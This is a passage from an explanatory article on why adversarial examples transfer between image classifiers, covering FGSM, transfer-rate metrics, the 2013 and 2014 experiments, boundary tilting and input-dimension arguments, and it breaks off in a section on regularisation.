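# The linearity explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models

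## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer between models?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In one early demonstration, a network labelled a set of photographs correctly but labelled altered copies "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell the copies from the originals. Other models often misclassify an example built against one model, including models with different designs and training data. Researchers call this transfer.

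Transfer lets an attacker fool a model without access to its internals. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple model on the answers, and used that model to build adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them, and a Google classifier attacked the same way misclassified 88.94%. Any theory of why adversarial examples exist must also explain why separately trained models share them. An influential explanation from 2014 holds that neural networks behave almost linearly and that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

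### Images, classifiers and small changes

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a standard test set in this field, consists of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a vector of about 150,000 numbers.

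A classifier is a function f that takes an image, represented as a vector of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. It usually computes a probability for every class and returns the most probable one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the input gradient g, a vector of the rates at which the loss changes with each pixel value. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly g · δ, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its entry in g. The gradient therefore gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step using this gradient, while iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

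The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its maximum norm or its Euclidean norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank the same perturbations differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, whereas turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of the maximum norm reasonable but arbitrary, since a person notices how many pixels change as well as how much. Most experiments still use the maximum norm and set a perturbation budget ε that no pixel's change may exceed.

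A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its prediction switches from one class to another. An attack succeeds if it moves x across this boundary within the perturbation budget. A second model has a different boundary in the same input space, and the example transfers if the same perturbation also moves x across that boundary.

### Source model, target model and two ways to count

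An attacker builds the adversarial example on the source model and then tries it on a separate target model. (Many papers write "surrogate" and "victim".) "Target" has a different meaning in "targeted attack", which succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, apply this distinction to pairs of models, so a targeted example transfers only if both models output the chosen class.

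Researchers use two different percentages to measure transfer. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images using the source model. Sixty of them fool the source, and 30 of those 60 also fool the target. Of the remaining 40, 5 fool the target.

- The **transfer rate** looks only at the examples that fooled the source: 30 out of 60, or 50%.
- The **transferred error rate** is the target's error on everything the attacker made: 35 out of 100, or 35%.

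The transfer rate applies to an attacker who checks each example on the source model and uses only those that fool it, while the transferred error rate applies to one who uses every example. The two can differ widely. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, from different random starting weights. With a repeated-step attack aimed at the class to which the source gave the lowest probability, the transfer rate from one copy to the other was 13% and the transferred error rate was 32%. Most of the 32% probably has little to do with the attack, because the transferred error rate includes mistakes the target would make on unaltered images, and a standard Inception v3 in the paper misclassified about 22% of those. The transfer rate largely excludes such mistakes because Kurakin and colleagues counted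 only images that the source had classified correctly before the change.

Papers on transfer do not define their metrics consistently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define "attack success rate" as the target's error on all the adversarial examples, which is the transferred error rate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the same phrase for a rate computed only over images that the target classified correctly before the attack. In Gu and colleagues' survey, the formula for "fooling rate" gives the transfer rate, but the glossary defines the term as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports error and transfer rate separately. When a paper gives only the transferred error rate, the relevant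 baseline is the target's error on clean images.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks have adversarial examples and that these examples transfer between models. In their targeted attack, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched over the weighting. They measured the perturbation by its distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel. On a 784-pixel digit, a distortion of 0.06 corresponds to a Euclidean norm of about 1.7.

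For the first transfer test, they trained six models on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers with different strengths λ of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. For each model, they altered the training images until it misclassified all of them, then tested every other model on those altered images. The attack aimed for a specific wrong label, but they counted any misclassification as transfer. The table gives the transferred error rates, with each model's error on unaltered training images for comparison.

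| Examples built on | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
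| Network, 100 units | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Unaltered images | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |

The clearest evidence is in the columns for the two networks. Neither network made any mistakes on the unaltered images or on images with random noise of size 0.1, so every error there comes from the adversarial perturbation. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the examples built on the 200-unit network, while the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those built on the 100-unit network. Transfer between two models can therefore be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

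The linear classifier with λ = 1 already erred on 21.2% of the clean images, so its error rates of 21.1% to 24.8% on examples from four of the five other models are weak evidence of transfer. The source models are also hard to compare, because the attack looks for the smallest change that fools each one, and a model that is hard to fool therefore yields larger perturbations. The linear classifier with λ = 1 needed more than twice the distortion that the 100-unit network did, which may be much of the reason its examples caused so many errors in other models.

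All six models had learned from the same images, so the shared errors might have been specific to that sample. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained one 100-unit network on each half, plus a third network on the first half with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. This time they altered the test images. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

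At the smallest distortion that fooled the source network, adversarial examples transferred weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data. The 100-unit network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the examples built on the network of the same design trained on the first half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. The researchers then lengthened each perturbation, keeping its direction, until the distortion was 0.1. The error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7% errors. Between the two networks trained on the same half, lengthening the perturbations raised the rate from 26.2% to 98% in one direction and from 6.25% to 96% in the other. Training on separate data therefore reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

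Papernot and colleagues later ran a larger test of the same kind, with five disjoint subsets of 10,000 MNIST images and five models of each type. They used a large perturbation, ε = 0.3, which is nearly a third of the range from black to white. At least 49% of the examples built on one neural network fooled another, and the rates exceeded 94% for logistic regression, a linear model.

Transfer between current image models is still common but very uneven. Wang and colleagues built examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using a standard iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255. The attack fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time. The same examples produced error rates of 57.9% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 14.5% on ViT, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

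### The "pockets" picture and why transfer did not fit it

Szegedy and colleagues' networks did very well on new test images and coped fairly well with random noise. Even when noise made digits hardly readable, the networks still labeled about half of them correctly. Yet a perturbation far smaller than that noise, in the right direction, always produced an error. The researchers described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, hard to find by random sampling around an image. As a tentative explanation, they suggested that the set of adversarial examples is "of extremely low probability" and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)".

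Tanay and Griffin made the analogy concrete with a classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier has perfect test accuracy. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so every test case has an adversarial example right next to it. In theory, then, a classifier can be highly accurate and still be vulnerable at every input.

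It is unclear whether trained networks are like this. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon University reading group, note that errors on a dense set need not affect a classifier's average error. The presenter agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that a countable dense subset of adversarial dog images exists. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained how training would create such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high non-linearity of deep networks.

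Transfer is a further problem for the pocket explanation. Suppose we compare Tanay and Griffin's classifier with a second one that errs on the rational numbers shifted by √2. The second classifier's errors are also dense and have probability zero, so it too has perfect accuracy and an adversarial example beside every input. But the two classifiers share no errors, so an adversarial number found for the first would never work on the second. If pockets come from accidents of each network's own training, two networks should behave roughly like this, but the experiments found that adversarial examples do transfer.

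The lengthened perturbations are also hard to reconcile with the idea that errors sit in tiny isolated pockets. If they did, pushing an example further along the same line should usually have moved it out of its pocket. Instead, the source networks still misclassified all of their lengthened examples, and the other networks misclassified many more than before.

None of this strictly refutes the idea. A real network's pockets must have some width, and the data might shape them so that networks trained for the same task have them in similar places. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the structure of these blind spots is connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way", but this restates the finding without explaining the connection. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that if adversarial examples occur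 only at very precise locations, it is surprising that several highly non-linear models err at the same ones. They added that models that misclassify the same adversarial example often assign it the same wrong class, and scattered pockets do not explain this either.

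## What does the linear explanation claim?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, so neither class's region can contain small pockets of the other. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed how such a model can still have adversarial examples. They then argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to fail in the same way, and that this explains transfer. The case that linear models can have adversarial examples is much stronger than the case that linearity explains transfer.

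### The dot-product argument

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should ignore differences that small because they carry no information about the scene, but a linear classifier may respond to them.

It computes a score w · x, where the vector w holds one weight per pixel, and chooses a class according to which side of a threshold the score falls. Adding a perturbation η to the image gives

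w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η,

so the score moves by w · η whatever the original image was. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixel i adds wᵢηᵢ to the score, and this is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w). (The paper prints this without the ε, evidently a slip.) Each pixel now adds ε|wᵢ|. If there are n pixel values and the average size of a weight is m, the total is

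w · η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The largest change to any one pixel stays at ε however big the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

If ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the score moves by about 0.03 for an MNIST digit (n = 784) and about 5.9 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph (n = 150,528). In logistic regression, a linear model that converts the score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 can raise an image's score from −3 (a probability of about 5%) to 2.9 (about 95%), while a shift of 0.03 would leave the probability at about 5%.

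Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because it pushes the score down about as often as up. If all the weights have size 0.01, noise of ±1/255 on every value of the photograph typically moves the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the aligned perturbation. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that networks cope with heavy noise but fail on tiny deliberate changes. It also suggests that training on noise should be a poor defence, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it was. Their maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits built against it after ordinary training, and 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε to every pixel.

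### The fast gradient sign method

Designers make deep networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs either zero or its input. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, and practitioners tune them to stay in the middle, where the S is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are therefore too linear to resist the perturbations that defeat linear models.

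To build such a perturbation, they treated the loss near the image as linear, so that adding η raises it by g · η, where g is the input gradient. Choosing η is then the earlier problem with g in place of w, and its solution, η = ε sign(g), is the FGSM step. Under this approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the attack of Szegedy and colleagues required solving an optimisation problem for every image.

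FGSM is exact for logistic regression. The gradient is always a multiple of w, so its signs are the same for every image in one class and reversed for the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked each of the following models with adversarial examples built on that same model.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
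| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits. In a separate demonstration with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, went from classifying one photograph as a panda with about 60% confidence to classifying it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

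Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for linearity, but it is only moderate evidence. If one step of size ε raises the loss, the gradient at the clean image still points roughly uphill across that distance, but a strongly curved loss can rise too. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is also about 64 times the 1/255 that motivated the argument. They argued that this budget was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The dot-product argument does predict that small images need larger budgets. With m = 0.01 and 784 pixels, moving the score by about 2 takes an ε of 0.25.

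A comparison with a less linear model seems more informative. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to a few learned points. A shallow one still misclassified 55.4% of the digits under FGSM with the same ε, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It was also a much weaker classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attack, but these fitted even their training data badly.

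### How linearity is supposed to produce transfer

The explanation so far concerns a single model. The argument for transfer adds several claims, which the paper does not separate, though each can be true or false independently.

The linear explanation first requires the network to be locally linear, meaning that its output is nearly linear in the input within the perturbation budget. The gradient then hardly changes there, so a perturbation computed at the clean image stays effective along its whole length.

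The linear explanation implies that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4, added different multiples of its FGSM perturbation, and plotted the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores changed in visibly straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's plain-language article on the same work, describes a similar result for a photograph of a car and reports that one network classified about 70% of random noise images as horses. Errors like these fill broad regions, which fits the 2013 experiments with lengthened perturbations. If direction matters most, one perturbation should also work on many different clean images.

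The perturbation also need not point exactly along the gradient. Any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss if ε is large enough, so a second model can have a somewhat different gradient and still fail. But the required ε can be much larger. Suppose all the weights are the same size, and a perturbation built on one model has the right sign for a second model on 60% of pixels. The other 40% of pixels work against it, which leaves a fifth of the full effect. In the photograph example, the score would move by 1.2 instead of 5.9, and the attacker would need an ε five times as large to make up the difference. Half of all random directions have a positive dot product with the gradient, but they are nearly useless, as the noise calculation showed.

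So the abundance of harmful directions cannot explain transfer by itself. The two models' gradients must also be substantially aligned, and local linearity does not explain why they would be. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly argues that, within a single model, linearity lets gradient attacks work but something else determines which directions are sensitive.

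Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks trained by current methods all resemble a reference linear classifier, the one learned on the same training set. They reasoned that this classifier learns about the same weights from different subsets of the data because learning algorithms generalise, and that stable weights lead to stable adversarial examples. They introduced the hypothesis mainly to explain why different models often assign an adversarial example the same wrong class.

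The weakest step in the argument, as originally stated, is the claim that models learn similar weights because they generalise. Two models that generalise make similar predictions on new images, but their weights can be quite different. If natural images hardly vary along some direction, the weight along it barely affects accuracy, though an attacker can exploit it. Tanay and Griffin based their theory of "boundary tilting" on this freedom in the weights.

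To test the linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and averaged their predictions. If adversarial examples came from quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed most of them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples built against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those built against a single member. Transfer was strong, but the conditions were easy, with one design, one training set and ε = 0.25. They also compared the wrong answers of a maxout network with those of a softmax and an RBF model. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not account for every shared mistake.

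### What should be true if the explanation is right

The claims lead to four predictions that other researchers can check.

- One step should be as good as many. On a plane the gradient is the same everywhere, so an iterative attack that recomputes it keeps moving in the same direction and ends where FGSM ends. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the linear theory as foundational but counts the greater strength of iterative attacks against it.
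- Separately trained models should have aligned gradients. Two unrelated vectors with 150,528 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so even weak alignment is easy to detect. Whether it is enough to carry an attack is another matter.
- Models fooled by the same example should tend to agree on the wrong class, and to agree more often than they would just because some classes look alike.
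- A linear model trained on the same data should share the networks' mistakes.

The first prediction depends on local linearity, and the others depend mostly on similarity between models. Two sharply curved networks could have well-aligned gradients, and two nearly linear ones could have unrelated gradients, so evidence against one part of the explanation doesn't refute the other.

The dot-product argument also implies that models with more input dimensions should be easier to fool, which was the first claim critics challenged.

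### Does vulnerability really grow with image size?

The quantity εmn is the change in the score, but whether the class flips depends on how far the score was from the threshold to begin with. For a linear classifier with threshold t, the smallest budget that flips an image is

ε = |w · x − t| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n increases, then w · x grows in proportion to the perturbation's effect.

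Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of digits. The researchers then moved each image along the weight vector until the classifier got 99% of them wrong. The required ε, measured in the Euclidean norm, was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That norm grows with the number of pixels, so the fair comparison is the typical change per pixel, which was 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones. The attack was hardly any easier on the large images, although they had 51 times as many inputs.

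Their second test was a toy problem in which linearity produces no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Moving an image with a black right half along the weight vector turns that half grey at the boundary and then white, which makes the image a real member of the other class. In the formula above, the image starts 2,500 from the threshold and the weights sum to 5,000, so the attacker must change every right-hand pixel by 0.5, and this would be the same for a larger image.

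Tanay and Griffin conceded that the toy problem is very artificial, but it is a counterexample to Goodfellow and colleagues' general claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". It does not contradict their weaker claim that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality". Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, also argued that high dimension is not necessary, since a badly angled boundary can lie very close to the data in two dimensions.

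Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear models and deep networks suffer from the same problem. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine random texture. This objection is less persuasive because, in the 2013 experiments, the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay was about as fragile as the two networks. A linear model's fragility depends on the strength of its weight decay, as Tanay and Griffin also found with their SVMs.

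The main reply on dimension came from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They accepted that the 2014 argument had overlooked that typical weights get smaller as inputs are added. Networks usually start with random weights of size about 1/√n, which keeps the scores at a steady scale. The perturbation's effect is then about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n, so vulnerability should still grow with image size, but in proportion to √n rather than n. From an MNIST digit to the colour photograph, it should grow by a factor of about 14 instead of 192. They proved that the √n rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of design.

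To test whether the sum of the absolute gradient entries still grows in proportion to √n after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradient sum grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, though by then the networks had begun to lose accuracy.

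Copying pixels made these networks more fragile, but interpolation did not do the same to Tanay and Griffin's SVMs. The difference probably comes from how the weights are set. An SVM given k copies of a pixel spreads the old weight evenly over them, so the sum of the absolute weights stays the same, and so does the perturbation budget needed to fool it. Random initial weights differ from copy to copy, so the sum of their absolute values grows with the image, but their effect on a normal image, where all copies match, does not grow.

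Training may never remove that excess, because each update to a first-layer unit adds some combination of the training images to its weights, and no such combination can alter a pattern that is absent from every image. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the data occupy only a low-dimensional part of the input space, standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients in directions orthogonal to the data. Smaller initial weights or an added penalty on large weights can reduce these gradients.

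Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They replaced every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels and found that ordinary networks became far easier to fool. They also proved that enlarging the images this way does not change the best robustness any classifier could achieve, once the perturbation budget is scaled to the image, and concluded that the weakness came from training. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Image content mattered more than size. A network for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, was much easier to fool than one for enlarged MNIST digits, with 3,136.

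Enlarging an image adds no detail, so enlarged copies are a special case. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and found that robustness generally fell as images grew, though under most attacks it was also poor for very small images. The largest test is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to four sizes and trained 192 networks. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, the number of inputs rises 39-fold, so the √n rule predicts that the typical pixel change needed to fool a network should fall by a factor of about 6. For the most robust network at each size, the root-mean-square pixel change needed to fool 90% of images fell by a factor of about 2.4 on food photographs and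 4.5 on AI-generated pictures. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures, the factor was about 11. These results support the trend, but the √n rule predicts its size only roughly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

The dot-product argument therefore still explains, in a weaker form, why networks trained in the usual way have adversarial examples, but it explains much less about why those examples transfer. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that most networks with random weights, if each layer is narrower than the last, have adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient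 step is enough to find them in random two-layer networks. Two untrained networks drawn independently have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation built on one should affect the other no more than random noise would. To the extent that a trained network's adversarial examples come from its random starting weights, they should not transfer either, so transfer has to come from the part of the weights that the training data determine.

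## When do two linear classifiers share an adversarial direction?

The linear explanation assumes that models are locally linear and that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Linear classifiers meet the first assumption exactly and over any distance, so only the second is in question. In practice, two linear classifiers can be equally accurate and still share few adversarial examples. The similarity of their weights depends largely on how training treats the directions in which images hardly vary.

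### How long a step has to be

Take two linear classifiers with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ at an angle θ to each other, and an image that both classify correctly. The image lies at Euclidean distance d₁ from the first decision boundary and d₂ from the second. Suppose both weight vectors point towards the wrong class. The shortest way to fool the first classifier is then to move the image along w₁. A step of length ε in that direction brings it only ε cos θ closer to the second boundary, because the second classifier responds only to the part of the step that lies along w₂. The example fools the second classifier if

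ε cos θ > d₂.

Suppose d₂ = 1. With a cosine of 0.5 the step must be longer than 2, and with a cosine of 0.1 it must be longer than 10. For a colour photograph with 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with w₂, so the step would have to be about 390 long, which is the distance from an all-black photograph to an all-white one.

The step must also be longer than d₁ to fool the first classifier. If the two boundaries are equally far away, the shortest step that fools the first classifier stops short of the second boundary, unless the two weight vectors are parallel. To fool both, the attacker has to make the step 1/cos θ times as long. This fits the 2013 experiments, in which longer perturbations transferred between networks much more often.

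*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same relation for any two models whose loss is nearly linear around the image. The target's loss rises by ε cos θ times the length of its input gradient. A direct attack would raise it by ε times that length, so cos θ is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that transfers. The length of the gradient depends only on the target, and a target with a large gradient is easier to fool whichever model the attack was made on.

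Under a maximum-norm limit of ε, the FGSM perturbation built on the first classifier is ε sign(w₁), which changes the second classifier's score by ε w₂ · sign(w₁). The best perturbation for the second classifier changes that score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w₂'s weights. The ratio of the first change to the second is the share of w₂'s total absolute weight on pixels where w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, minus the share on pixels where they have opposite signs.

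This ratio can depend on which classifier the perturbation is built on. Suppose there are 100 pixels, and w₂ has half its total absolute weight on 10 of them, with the rest spread evenly over the other 90. The weights in w₁ are all the same size, and their signs match those of w₂ on the 10 heavy pixels and on 45 of the others. A perturbation built on the first classifier has half of the full effect on the second, because the effects of the 90 lighter pixels cancel out. A perturbation built on the second has only a tenth of the full effect on the first, because every pixel counts equally there and the signs agree on 55 pixels and disagree on 45.

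Even well-aligned classifiers have adversarial examples that they do not share. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) worked out when a perturbation can flip one linear classifier's prediction and leave another's score exactly unchanged. They treated the second classifier as the true rule for labelling images, but the geometry is the same for any pair. The attacker removes from w₁ the part that lies along w₂ and steps along what remains. In the Euclidean norm, a step of length ε succeeds if ε sin θ is at least d₁, where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂ and d₁ is the image's distance from the first classifier's boundary. When cos θ is 0.5, the step need only be about 15% longer than the shortest attack on the first classifier.

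They also calculated how often such a perturbation exists when the images are random Gaussian vectors. If the budget is a tenth of an image's typical length and the cosine is 0.9, one exists for 78% of images with 784 inputs and nearly all images with 150,528. Real images are not Gaussian, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a high cosine makes transfer likely for an attacker who follows the source's gradient, without making the two classifiers fail on the same inputs.

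### Boundary tilting

Accuracy does not guarantee a high cosine. Suppose that natural images do not vary at all in the direction of some unit vector u, so that u · x = 0 for every natural image x. On MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are always black. Adding a multiple k of u to a classifier's weights gives w′ = w + ku, and then

w′ · x = w · x + k(u · x) = w · x.

The new classifier gives every natural image the same score as the old one, so the two are equally accurate. However, an adversarial example need not be a natural image, so an attacker can add some of u to it. Because u has a large weight in the new classifier, a small amount is enough to change the predicted class.

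Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) did this in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* to a logistic regression model that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s. They set u to the direction in which the training images varied least and made five classifiers with values of k from 0 to 100. Each misclassified 2.0% of the test images, but the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification shrank as k grew.

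A small numerical example shows the effect on transfer. Suppose w and u are unit vectors at right angles, k = 3, and an image has a score of 1. The image is at distance 1 from the untilted boundary. The tilted weight vector has length √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, so the image is at distance 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32 from the tilted boundary. The cosine between the two weight vectors is also 0.32.

A step of length 1 against w lowers both scores from 1 to 0, so a step that just fools the untilted classifier also fools the tilted one. The shortest step that reaches the tilted boundary has length 0.32. It lies mostly along u, which the untilted classifier ignores, so it lowers the untilted score only from 1 to 0.9 and moves the image a tenth of the way to the untilted boundary. In general the fraction is 1/(1 + k²), so at k = 100 it is about one ten-thousandth.

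A third classifier, w + 3v, is tilted by the same amount in another unused direction, v, at right angles to both w and u. Each natural image gets the same score from all three classifiers. The table shows how far the attacker must move to reach each classifier's boundary when moving in the best direction for the source.

| Direction taken from | Untilted target | Target tilted along u | Target tilted along v |
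|---|---|---|---|
| Untilted source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source tilted along u | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| Source tilted along v | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

The two tilted classifiers are equally easy to fool, but adversarial examples transfer poorly between them because each is vulnerable in a different direction. The untilted classifier is the hardest to fool and the best source of adversarial examples for attacking the others.

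The linear classifiers in the 2013 experiments showed a similar one-way pattern. Adversarial examples built on the classifier with the strongest weight decay often fooled the one with the weakest, but hardly any transferred the other way. Tilting is a plausible cause, though nobody measured the angles between those classifiers.

Real data rarely have exactly zero variance in a useful direction, but very low variance has nearly the same effect. Tanay and Griffin calculated this effect for normally distributed data whose standard deviation along u is a thousandth of that along the original weights. Rotating the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards u changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of images, even though the two weight vectors are 72° apart, a cosine of 0.31.

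Image datasets can have little variance in most of their dimensions. According to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, 153 of MNIST's 784 dimensions hold 95% of the variance, as do 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072.

Tanay and colleagues tilted their classifiers on purpose, however, and ordinary training might not do so.

Ordinary training leaves the random starting weights unchanged in directions where the data have no variance. In the paper on two-layer ReLU networks, adding up these unchanged parts of the weights, with signs set by the output weights, gives a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. This perturbation should not transfer to a network with a different random start. The proof covers only networks in which training changes just the first layer and the dimensions without variance outnumber the hidden units by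 more than 30 to 1.

### What regularisation does to the weights

The strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, determines how far a linear classifier tilts along directions in which the data vary slightly. Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven regularisation strengths and compared each one with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest centroid classifier's weight vector is the difference between the two average images.

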